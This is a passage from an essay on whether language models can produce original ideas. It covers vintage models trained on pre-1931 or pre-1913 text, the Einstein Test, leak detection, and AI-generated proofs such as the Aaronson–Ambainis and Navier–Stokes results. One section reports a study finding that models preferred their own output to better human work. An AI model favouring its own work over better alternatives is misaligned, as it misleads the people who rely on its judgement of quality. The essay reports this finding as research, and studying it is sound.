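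Some of these tokens look trivial. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain. But most of the benefit came from later choices. On one problem, for example, the trained model checked whether two sets of solutions overlapped, which the base model had not done.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the training had only sharpened the base model, making its likely answers even likelier. They sharpened its output directly, using a sampling method that favours whole answers with a high probability under the base model. This helped on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on the AIME. So reinforcement learning did something more specific than sharpening, at least in this model, although the base model could still write 96% of the text.

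These experiments used fairly small models and mostly competition problems, so they can't settle how much reinforcement learning adds in the leading models, which have had far more of it. But either answer is a problem for the serialisation argument. If Yue and colleagues are right, the base model could already solve these problems, and it got that ability from text that had supposedly lost the structure of thought. If their critics are right, models learn things from their own scored attempts that the text didn't give them, so a limit on what text contains isn't a limit on what those models can do.

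## Tests that keep an idea out of the training text

It is hard to show that an idea was absent from trillions of tokens of training text, so people can dispute almost any claim that a model originated one. Researchers can get around this by training a model only on text from before anyone had the idea, then testing whether the model reaches it. They call this a vintage model. Another advantage of the method is that researchers already know whether the idea was any good.

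A test that excludes knowledge from after a certain date needs a new model trained from scratch, so that the knowledge is missing from its weights. Telling a current model to ignore everything that happened after that date would be far cheaper, but Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that this doesn't reliably remove the later knowledge.

### The 1911 proposal and the Einstein Test

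The best-known proposal comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he proposed it at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. His test would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis meant this as a test of artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. That is a much higher bar than originality, since a model could have many new ideas without matching Einstein.

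A 1911 cutoff is too late to test the jump that Zahavy thinks a language model can't make. Einstein thought of the equivalence principle in 1907 and published it soon afterwards, and in 1911 he published a paper on how gravity affects light. A complete collection of physics up to 1911 would include both, so the jump would already be in the training text. A test of it needs a cutoff before 1907. With the 1911 cutoff, the model would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time and find the equations for it, which would be an enormous achievement.

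A more detailed protocol, also called the Einstein Test, appeared in May 2026. It works like this:

1. The developers submit their system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough that the developers don't know about in advance, and collects the knowledge that existed before it. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test.
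3. The testers tell the system which problems scientists of the time were trying to solve, without pointing to facts whose importance only became clear later.
4. Another team acts as a research assistant. If the system asks for the result of an experiment, the team supplies it, provided that scientists of the time could have done the experiment.
5. The test ends when the system gives an answer or gives up. To pass, the answer has to be formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

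The fourth step partly meets the Anvilwright essayist's demand for something "coupled to a world", because the system can find out things that nobody had written down.

The third step is hard because the question can reveal part of the answer. For special relativity, the protocol suggests asking the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But time dilation is a consequence of Einstein's theory, and experimenters didn't observe it until the 1930s. A physicist in 1904 who was told that moving clocks run slow, and only had to explain why, would have been a good part of the way to the theory.

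### Talkie, a model from 1930

The experiments so far are much more modest. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford describe a vintage model with 13 billion weights, which they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States.

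General relativity is therefore in Talkie's training text, so the model would have to come up with a later idea. Levine and colleagues suggest Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers. They report no attempt at this test, but they did measure three other things.

The first test measured how poorly Talkie predicted the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions got worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The researchers also compared Talkie with a "modern twin", a model with the same architecture trained on web text with the same amount of computing. The twin did better on average. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models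 were similar at basic language understanding and work with numbers.

The third measurement is the most relevant to originality. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few functions in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. Asked to write the function that decodes it, Talkie repeated the encoding function with a minus sign in place of a plus.

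Ciphers of this kind are ancient, so the model had probably read about them, and most of the answer was in the prompt. All the vintage models' correct programs were either one line long or small changes to the examples. The result is still unusually clean, because old books are unlikely to contain Python by accident and an automatic test, rather than a reader's interpretation, decided whether each program worked. Levine and colleagues also found that vintage models improved slowly at this task with scale, although models trained on the web did far better.

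### Asking a model from 1900 about light and gravity

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closer to what Hassabis had in mind. Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with about 3.3 billion weights, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) describes what happened in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an Einstein-style scientific breakthrough?"), drawing on a report in *Nature*.

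Hla gave the model descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light carries energy in separate packets, later called photons. In one answer, the model suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which sounds a lot like photons.

GPT-1900's idea of "independent pulses" may be less of a discovery than it sounds. In the late 1890s the physicist George Stokes explained the newly discovered X-rays as a series of independent pulses in the ether, and GPT-1900 could have taken the idea from there. Applying it to the photoelectric effect would still be a combination in Boden's sense, and quite a sensible one. But the energy of each of Einstein's packets, unlike that of Stokes's pulses, depends on the frequency of the light. This allowed Einstein to predict how the electrons'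 energy would change with the light's colour, which can't be predicted from "independent pulses" alone.

Hla's prompt about gravity included Einstein's thought experiment about a physicist in an accelerating lift. The cutoff had kept the equivalence principle out of the training text, but the thought experiment supplied most of it. A model that answers that gravity and acceleration have the same effects is therefore only completing Einstein's reasoning.

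Zhang Jiaxin reports that the model failed in most cases. It could produce plausible talk about physics, but it mostly imitated old books and didn't grasp how the phenomena were related. Hla also considers it too small for meaningful reasoning. Hla's model card for *GPT-1905* describes a sibling model with the same number of weights, trained on about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905. That text covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons, but not photons or special relativity. This makes the model a fairer starting point, because Einstein had also read Planck and Lorentz.

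Hindsight also affects which answers get attention. A reader notices "independent pulses" because they know about photons. Suppose one in 500 of a model's answers resembles a later discovery purely by luck. Someone who reads 1,000 answers then has about an 86% chance of finding at least one (1 − (499/500)^1000).

Picking the best of many attempts is legitimate if the checker uses only what people knew at the time. Such a checker is possible for general relativity. Astronomers in 1911 knew that Newton's theory got Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, so a program could calculate the orbit under each theory the model proposed and keep the theories that match the observed orbit. Einstein tested his own theory this way in November 1915. There is no similar checker for identifying a promising remark about pulses, so testers who rely on human judgement should at least decide in advance how many answers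 to read and what will count as a success.

### Looking for knowledge that shouldn't be there

Modern text easily gets into old collections. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or an old book may have a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues used software to find and remove documents containing anachronisms. An early version of Talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-weight version learned a little about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war.

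Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to be stricter. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, after removing library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. They then tested it and several other vintage models for knowledge of later years, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025.

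One of their tests measures surprise in bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

If the model gives an 80-byte description a probability of 2^−96, the surprise is 96/80 = 1.2 bits per byte. The base version of Talkie averaged 1.14 for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for events after it. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 before and 1.60 after.

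A real cutoff should produce a rise like this, but the rise doesn't prove that there is one. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes similar tests of Chinese models, using year-by-year histories compiled after 1840. Models of older text predicted the later years less well than a modern model did, whether or not their training text stopped at 1840. This was true even of a model whose training text included one of the histories in the test. Old text differs from new text in many ways, and a model can predict a passage poorly because its style is unfamiliar, even when the facts in it were in the training text.

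In their other, more direct test, Luo and colleagues asked each model whether it knew about an event, and a modern model judged the answers to 1,744 of these questions. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard didn't require the right year. The table gives the results for versions of the three models that were later trained to follow instructions.

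| Model | Earlier events recalled (strict) | Earlier events recalled (relaxed) | Later events recalled (strict) | Later events recalled (relaxed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The tests detected few leaks, with about nine later events out of 1,025 for Talkie, but they may have missed others. These models also fail to recall most of what they should have learned, so failure to recall a later event is weak evidence that it was absent from the training text. The base version of Talkie recalled only 2.9% of the earlier events under the strict standard, compared with 34.5% after the later training. Much of that knowledge was presumably already in the base model but couldn't be elicited by the questions, and leaked knowledge could go undetected in the same way.

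Luo and colleagues also traced some leaks to their likely sources. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. These facts probably came from later volumes of two official series, one on mineral resources, begun in 1882, and one from the House of Representatives, begun in 1789. The library data gave the year each series started, so the later volumes passed the filter.

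The same mistake could ruin a test of relativity. The German journal *Annalen der Physik* began in the 1790s and published Einstein's main paper on general relativity in 1916, so dating that volume by the journal's first year would let the theory into the training text. A leak rate below 1% is reassuring about history in general, but one misdated volume can spoil a test that depends on a single idea.

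### Modern teachers

Modern knowledge can also enter after pre-training, when developers teach a vintage model to answer questions. Levine and colleagues started with questions and answers that they made from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period. But they then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score Talkie's answers, and finished the training with conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After reinforcement learning, one smaller version of Talkie wrote in listicles.

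Listicles are harmless in a test of physics, but they show how a modern judge can change a model without supplying any facts. If the judge gives higher scores to answers that agree with modern physics, training can make the model more likely to propose photons than its training text alone would. This probably matters little for Talkie, because its judge scored how well it followed instructions, but it would matter a great deal if someone used a modern model to reward good physics. GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that a modern model had written freely.

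Luo and colleagues avoided much of this by requiring every answer in TypewriterLM's later training to use only words from a particular old source, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. A version of the 1913 model then wrote the questions for most of the remaining answers, which numbered roughly 288,000. Even with these restrictions, TypewriterLM followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900.

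### Too little text, and most of it badly copied

Talkie's 260 billion tokens are a small fraction of what a leading model is trained on, and much of the text is in poor condition because the software that reads scanned pages often turns them into nonsense. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on text from conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on copies typed out by people, using the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software reads the pages better but sometimes inserts modern facts, which undermine the test more than nonsense does.

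The effects show up in tests of common sense. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most sensible of four continuations of an everyday scene. Talkie scored 49.8%, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many weights. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with 4 billion weights, scored 65.9%. Part of this gap comes from the questions being in modern English. When Luo and colleagues had questions on timeless subjects rewritten in the prose of around 1800, Talkie scored 52.3% and Qwen3-4B only 54.0%.

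Writing good answers is harder than recognising them. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world of 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers, but couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write their own. A test of originality depends on the ability to write good answers.

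Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Nobody can produce more text from before 1931, so pre-training alone is unlikely to produce a vintage model as capable as the leading models of 2026. Reinforcement learning might narrow the gap. A developer could train a vintage model on mathematical problems and use a proof checker to score its attempts, which would improve its reasoning without teaching it any later physics. The problems would have to come from the mathematics of the period, though, because the geometry that general relativity needs is part of what the model has to arrive at on its own.

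### Disguising a known discovery

Another approach avoids the shortage of old text by testing modern models on disguised versions of discoveries they have read about. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) turn landmark discoveries into conceptual puzzles that leave out the field's technical terms, and ask models to solve them. This costs far less than training a vintage model, and anyone can apply it to the strongest models available.

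The weakness of disguising a known idea is that the answer is still in the model's weights, so the model may recognise the idea. A puzzle about gravity has to include enough detail to be solvable, and that detail may be enough for a model trained on texts about general relativity to recognise the theory.

A wrong answer may only mean that the puzzle was hard to understand without the technical terms. A right answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may have recognised the discovery rather than reasoned its way to it. A vintage model with a sound cutoff removes this ambiguity because it hasn't read about the discovery, but vintage models are currently much weaker than the models that have.

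### What a failure or a success would mean

A failure by any existing vintage model is very weak evidence that language models in general can't originate ideas. Hla's model failed to discover quantum mechanics, but it is too small to reason well about anything. Even a strong model's failure would have to be compared with how people do. Thousands of physicists in 1911 could read the same journals as Einstein, and nearly all of them failed the test too, but nobody concludes from this that they never had an original idea.

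Easier discoveries would be more informative. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both worked out how to send speech along a wire. If several people had an idea independently, the knowledge of the time was presumably enough to produce it. Testing models on a series of such ideas, from simple patents up to relativity, would show how far a model gets and whether larger models get further.

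Researchers also lack the right comparison model because, as Yakura and colleagues point out, no available model differs from a vintage one only in its cutoff. Talkie's modern counterpart has the same architecture, but it learned from web pages instead of old books, so their training texts differ in style, subject matter and scanning errors as well as date. GPT-1900 and GPT-1905 are a closer match, but one was trained on nearly twice as much text as the other.

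How much a success shows depends on how well the testers ruled out leaks. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model can reach the idea unaided and a 2% chance that a document containing it has leaked into the training text, and that either would lead to a success. A success is then twice as likely to come from a leak as from the model reaching the idea itself. If better filtering cuts the chance of a leak to 0.1%, the odds become ten to one that the model reached the idea itself. A success by a very weak model should be treated with more suspicion than one by a strong model, because a weak model is less likely to reach the idea unaided.

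A success that passed these checks would be very hard to reconcile with the last step of the serialisation argument, because the model would have learned only from text and still originated an idea. A critic could still object that people had chosen the problem. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that a paradigm-shifting discovery in physics takes more than better predictions. An AI system would also have to identify the right questions, pursue a risky hypothesis long enough to test it, and build a new theoretical framework. The Einstein Test covers the last two requirements, but the testers supply the question.

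*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) objects more generally that the people who design a rediscovery test know what they are looking for. This knowledge can affect how they represent the data or analyse the results without their noticing. The paper therefore recommends going beyond rediscovery and looking for understanding that is new to everyone. Frontier models have since solved problems that were open when the models were trained. Nobody knew the answers to these problems, so testers could not have hinted at them.

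## What current models have added to mathematics and research

A model that solves an open problem can't have copied the solution, but it may have copied the methods, because its training text contains most of the techniques mathematicians have published. To find out how much of a proof is new, someone who knows the field has to trace each step to its source. Four theoretical computer scientists have done this for one of the major results of autumn 2026. Tracing the Navier–Stokes result has turned into a dispute over credit, and the work has hardly begun for two even newer results.

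### A proof that experts have taken apart

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know when a quantum computer can be exponentially faster than an ordinary one. The famous examples, such as Peter Shor's method for factoring numbers, rely on a hidden repeating pattern that only a tiny fraction of possible inputs have. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which dates to 2008, is about polynomials, but it implies that for yes-or-no questions on most inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer looks at the input than an ordinary one.

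Take a polynomial p whose variables are bits and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is how much p changes, on average, when you flip that bit:

influence of bit i = average of (p(x) − p(x with bit i flipped))²

The conjecture says that if a polynomial p varies a reasonable amount and its degree d isn't too high, at least one bit of its input has a reasonable amount of influence. An ordinary computer can use this to imitate a quantum one. It takes p to be the probability that the quantum computer answers yes, then repeatedly reads the most influential remaining bit until p hardly varies. Before 2026, the best guaranteed influence for polynomials in general shrank exponentially as d grew, so the imitation could take far too long.

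*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) proves that some bit always has an influence of at least c × (variance of p)^(5/2) ÷ d⁶, where c is a fixed positive number. Turturean, who works at the startup Physical Superintelligence, states that AI models produced the mathematics. Turturean chose the problem, built the system and edited the paper, which a model had drafted. In the system, copies of a non-public Anthropic model looked for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised one another. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that the system found a complete proof on the third day and later improved it twice.

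*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explains the argument to other specialists and describes where its steps came from.

| Step | Origin |
|---|---|
| Measure how hard it is to change the answer at an input with "fractional certificates" | Known: Tal; Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan |
| Show that low-degree polynomials have cheap certificates | Known: Agarwal and Ben-David |
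| Turn p into a yes-or-no function by asking whether it is above some level | Known: part of a plan by Lovett and Zhang |
| Show that cheap certificates force some bit to have influence | New |
| Prove this by rearranging the inputs, using determinants | New, but it extends a lemma by Reimer |

The fourth step is easiest to follow with a small example. At each input, give every bit a weight, so that any set of flips that changes the answer has a total weight of at least 1. The weights are a fractional certificate, and their sum is its cost. Here are the cheapest certificates for a function that answers yes only when both of its two bits are on:

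| Input | Flips that change the answer | Weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | either bit, or both | 1, 1 | 2 |
| on, off | the second bit | 0, 1 | 1 |
| off, on | the first bit | 1, 0 | 1 |
| off, off | both bits together | ½, ½ | 1 |

The new inequality is

largest influence ≥ 4 × (average of 1/cost, counting only yes inputs) × (average of 1/cost, counting only no inputs)

where each average runs over all the inputs and the ones it doesn't count contribute zero. In the example, the yes input contributes ¼ × ½ and the no inputs contribute ¾ × 1, so the right-hand side is 3/8. Each bit has an influence of ½, because flipping it changes the answer whenever the other bit is on.

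Lovett and Zhang had hoped to finish their plan with a different inequality, which in its simplest form used only the certificate sizes on one side, but that inequality is false. Suppose the bits are divided into many small groups, and the function outputs yes if every bit in at least one group is on. Every yes input has a small certificate, because pointing to one such group is enough, but no single bit has much influence. The new inequality still holds in this example because the no inputs need very large certificates.

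A version of the inequality that used the highest cost on each side would have followed from results published years earlier, but it wouldn't have been enough. When you turn p into a yes-or-no function, the inputs where p is very close to the chosen level get enormous costs, and a worst-case version would depend entirely on them. A few such inputs need not dominate an average. Blanc and colleagues say the averaging is the new part, and as far as they know, nobody had proved the inequality before, even for ordinary certificates.

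The "magical step" in the proof of the inequality needs a way of rearranging the yes inputs that flips certain bits of each one and doesn't leave any bit unflipped too often. Some rearrangements that meet the second requirement can't be repaired to meet the first, so the obvious plan of finding one and repairing it fails. The model's proof instead adds up all the rearrangements, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign, as a determinant does. Many cancel out, and any that survive can be repaired. Reimer's lemma already guaranteed a rearrangement that met the first requirement, but it didn't limit how often a bit could be left unflipped.

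So the problem, most of the plan and several of the tools already existed. But the model produced an inequality that four specialists hadn't seen before and that did what the false one was supposed to do. This is the clearest case so far of a worthwhile idea that was apparently in neither the training text nor the prompt. If a doctoral student had produced it, it would be hard to deny that it was original. Still, it doesn't change how anyone thinks about quantum computing, and *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) reaches the same result another way, drawing on a 2005 inequality about decision trees.

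Other results rely much more on an existing method. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports on searches for elliptic curves of high rank, which are equations of a certain kind with many independent solutions in fractions. In a few months, AI-assisted searches found new curves that raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. The main idea for finding them came from a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

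### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The official statement allows a solution in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. If u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f the force, then

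∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − νΔu = f

The difficulty is to design a flow u that blows up while f stays smooth, as the problem requires. It is easy to get a solution that blows up by choosing such a u and defining f as the left-hand side of the equation, but f will then normally blow up too. For f to stay smooth, the enormous terms on the left must cancel precisely.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent several years constructing forced blow-ups for related equations, but the forces were still rough. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then continued their programme in a private collaboration. On 15 August 2026, after most of a year of slow progress, they obtained blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations, the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous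 medium*, a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, also describes Buckmaster and Alpöge's work as building on that of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

Buckmaster says explicitly that he and Alpöge did not propose the programme, and neither did a language model. But models did a lot of the work that followed. Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup*, a mathematician's blog post, says that the pair used them "to get the details right". That may understate the models' contribution. Buckmaster recalls that the first model-written proof Alpöge sent was the most horrendous he had ever read, and that the two of them worked around the clock to understand it, a struggle that would be unusual if the models had only filled in the details.

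On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof of forced blow-up for the full Navier–Stokes equations. The article *Navier-Stokes*, from the Portuguese-language weather site Tempo.com, describes how the company's system found it. OpenAI began the run on 1 September and gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a blow-up. The successful group, of about 10,000 agents, first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, a decisive step, and finished after about 88 hours. Writing the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verifying it took another 17 hours.

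Buckmaster suspects that this wasn't a coincidence. Almost nobody else he knew of was trying the forced route, and he doesn't think a system given only the problem statement would arrive at it within days. He says OpenAI's staff eventually agreed, in a call on 6 September, that they had started after hearing about his and Alpöge's work. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his sessions with its coding tool, which contained all the pair's drafts, and says he got no answer. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), OpenAI denies having seen the work.

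The Week's *Proof* repeats a charge that OpenAI "ripped off" unpublished work, but Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether the company used his data and isn't accusing anyone. His argument from the choice of route has a weakness, because the official problem lists the forced versions as acceptable answers, so a company that set agents to work on every version would have had some on the forced route anyway. That doesn't explain how the agents finished so quickly.

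The dispute matters for originality because it concerns which ideas the model may have got from its prompt or training text. The basic plan was already in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's public papers, so no one credits the model with it. If OpenAI's system also received a hint about smooth forces, or learned from the drafts, only the step from Euler to Navier–Stokes could be its own.

Experts had disagreed about how big that step would be. RMF24's *AI pomogła zbliżyć się do rozwiązania słynnego problemu matematycznego* reports that Tao saw no fundamental obstacle to extending the Euler method. Camilla Nobili of the University of Surrey thought repeating the same techniques wouldn't be enough, because friction smooths a flow and works against a blow-up. If Nobili was right, OpenAI's proof must contain something the Euler proof didn't. An account like the one by Blanc and colleagues could settle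 whether it does.

Several mathematicians were impressed by the proof, but not by its originality. In The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), Benjamin Antieau says that the system followed an approach that mathematicians had developed over many years. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford says that models still don't make "the kind of leaps of creativity" that create new mathematics. Anima Anandkumar's team solved a simplified form of the problem using a neural network with the laws of physics built in. She considers OpenAI's system more reliant on people than hers, although people had to design hers too.

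They said this in September. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up with no outside force, so the proof could not rely on choosing a force f to produce the blow-up.

### Two proofs that nobody has finished reading

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out that for a 13-by-13 table, each is a sum of more than six billion products. A shortcut computes that determinant in only a few thousand steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows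 faster than any power of the table's size.

Anthropic names an internal research version of Claude as the author of its 70-page paper. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that OpenAI's proof followed about six hours later and differs from Anthropic's in approach and in some parts. If neither system learned from the other, this resembles Bell and Gray's work on the telephone. The knowledge available in 2026 was enough to reach the result in more than one way.

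It's much harder to say which ideas in the two proofs are new. Both have Lean versions, so the result is secure. But Lean checks whether each step follows from earlier ones and doesn't record who thought of it. Anthropic's documentation stated that no human mathematician had checked its proof, so nobody could yet compare it with earlier work.

Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) suggests that many of the season's results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers with more than two dimensions), and that AI is therefore creating general mathematical tools, which would be far more impressive than solving isolated problems. But the article names no mathematician who holds this view, and people have used the geometry of tensors to study matrix multiplication for decades.

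The Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, is an even more extreme case. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the proof that Alpöge found working with Claude and released on 20 November. It is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language, and came without an ordinary paper. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and confirmed that every step was valid.

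In March 2026, Tao had said that people prize such problems partly because, to solve them, "a new type of mathematics has to be created", or a new connection found between distant fields. If he was right, the 17 million lines contain the sort of idea that critics say models can't have. But he was describing what mathematicians expected of a proof they hadn't seen, and a very long argument made of known techniques might have been enough. Understanding AI concludes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet.

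Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. They are still working through it. If it is correct, they will be able to compare it with the model's proof and see whether both needed the same new ideas.

### What the Fields medallists object to

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say companies are harming the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark, when mathematicians value solutions mainly as a sign of understanding. Tao, who signed the declaration, wrote that the goal is reached but "at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed". In *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is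 on a 'war footing'*, Bumiller reports that Tao fears AI companies use mathematics mainly to test their models, while young mathematicians may lose years of work.

The medallists' objection bears on the value condition in the standard definition of creativity. If an idea lies somewhere in 17 million lines of code and nobody can find it, mathematicians can't yet use it to prove other theorems, even though it was used to prove one. The medallists aren't denying that models can have ideas, and their objection would stand even if every one of these proofs were full of new ones.

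This problem can be temporary. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson accepts the proof of his own conjecture without fully understanding it. But Blanc and colleagues, who had early access from Physical Superintelligence, published their explanation of the proof within days of the announcement, and others can now use the new inequality. It helped that the argument was short. OpenAI released 706 results at once in October, and there aren't enough specialists to explain all of them quickly.

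### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. Someone has to carry out an idea to find out whether it's any good, which is slow, so many studies ask people to rate written ideas instead.

The best-known study of research ideas generated by language models is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, some to write ideas on seven topics and others to review ideas without knowing who or what had written them. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet also generated ideas, and the team rewrote all the ideas in one style so that the prose wouldn't reveal their source. Reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the researchers' ideas, but rated the model's ideas slightly lower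 for feasibility.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then tested whether such ratings hold up after the ideas are carried out. They assigned ideas at random to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. New reviewers judged the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the model's ideas fell much further than scores for the people's ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the people's ideas ended up ahead on many measures.

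This is some of the best evidence for the version of the serialisation argument that rests on omission. That version predicted that a model would be better at producing what looks like a finished idea than at finding one that works, and the model's ideas looked better than they were. But the study used one model from 2024, and omission isn't the only explanation. A researcher who proposes an idea has often tried something similar before, which the model had no chance to do.

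More recent models still have some of these faults. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

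That last habit may help explain how AI systems could prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month. A search with a checker doesn't rely on the model to judge its own work. In Epoch's tasks, models got no feedback that their first attempt was mediocre, so they had little reason to make a second.

### Are models' ideas more original than people's?

Outside research, people often rate models' ideas as more original than other people's. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) asked 140 people and seven language models to invent new features for ten everyday products, such as a backpack or a sofa. Half the time they supplied a random source of inspiration, such as a cactus or a symphony orchestra, and otherwise they asked for a feature that would fill an unmet need. OpenAI's o3, one of the seven models, rewrote all the ideas as short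 product descriptions, and about 900 members of the public rated them.

The models' ideas were, on average, more original than people's. A random source helped people at almost any distance from the product, but it gave the models no overall benefit. Only the highest-rated models gained from it, and only when the source was especially remote. Liu and colleagues had expected that the models might not benefit, because a model trained on texts from every field can already reach distant ideas without being prompted. They also had people rate usefulness and feasibility separately, since a prompt that makes ideas more original can make them less useful or less feasible.

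People tended to borrow surface features from the sources, while models tended to borrow structure and function. One example in the paper is a mattress based on a toothbrush, with fine bristles that brush away dead skin. Bohr also borrowed structure when he modeled the atom on the solar system, and Boden counts that as combinational creativity. If models only recombined in the sense of joining words that often occur together, they should have been worse than people at borrowing structure, not better.

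*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) measures the originality of an imagined alien creature by counting how many of ten features differ in kind from those of Earth animals, rather than by asking anyone for an overall opinion. A creature that rolls scores a point for movement, but one with six legs does not, because it still walks. The test adapts a task by the psychologist Thomas Ward, who asked people to imagine a creature from another planet. Most of the creatures had legs, matching left and right sides and other features of animals on Earth, even when professional science-fiction writers invented them.

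Given a simple request to imagine an alien, ten models departed from Earth animals more often on average than 100 people did on each of ten features. The comparison isn't quite fair to the people, because any feature left out of a description counts as Earth-like. Models write long descriptions easily, while the people were doing a small paid task that typically took them about eleven minutes.

The prompt also made an enormous difference. These are average scores out of ten for three of the models:

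| Model | "Imagine a creature" | "As different from any Earth creature as possible" | A planet with ten times Earth's gravity |
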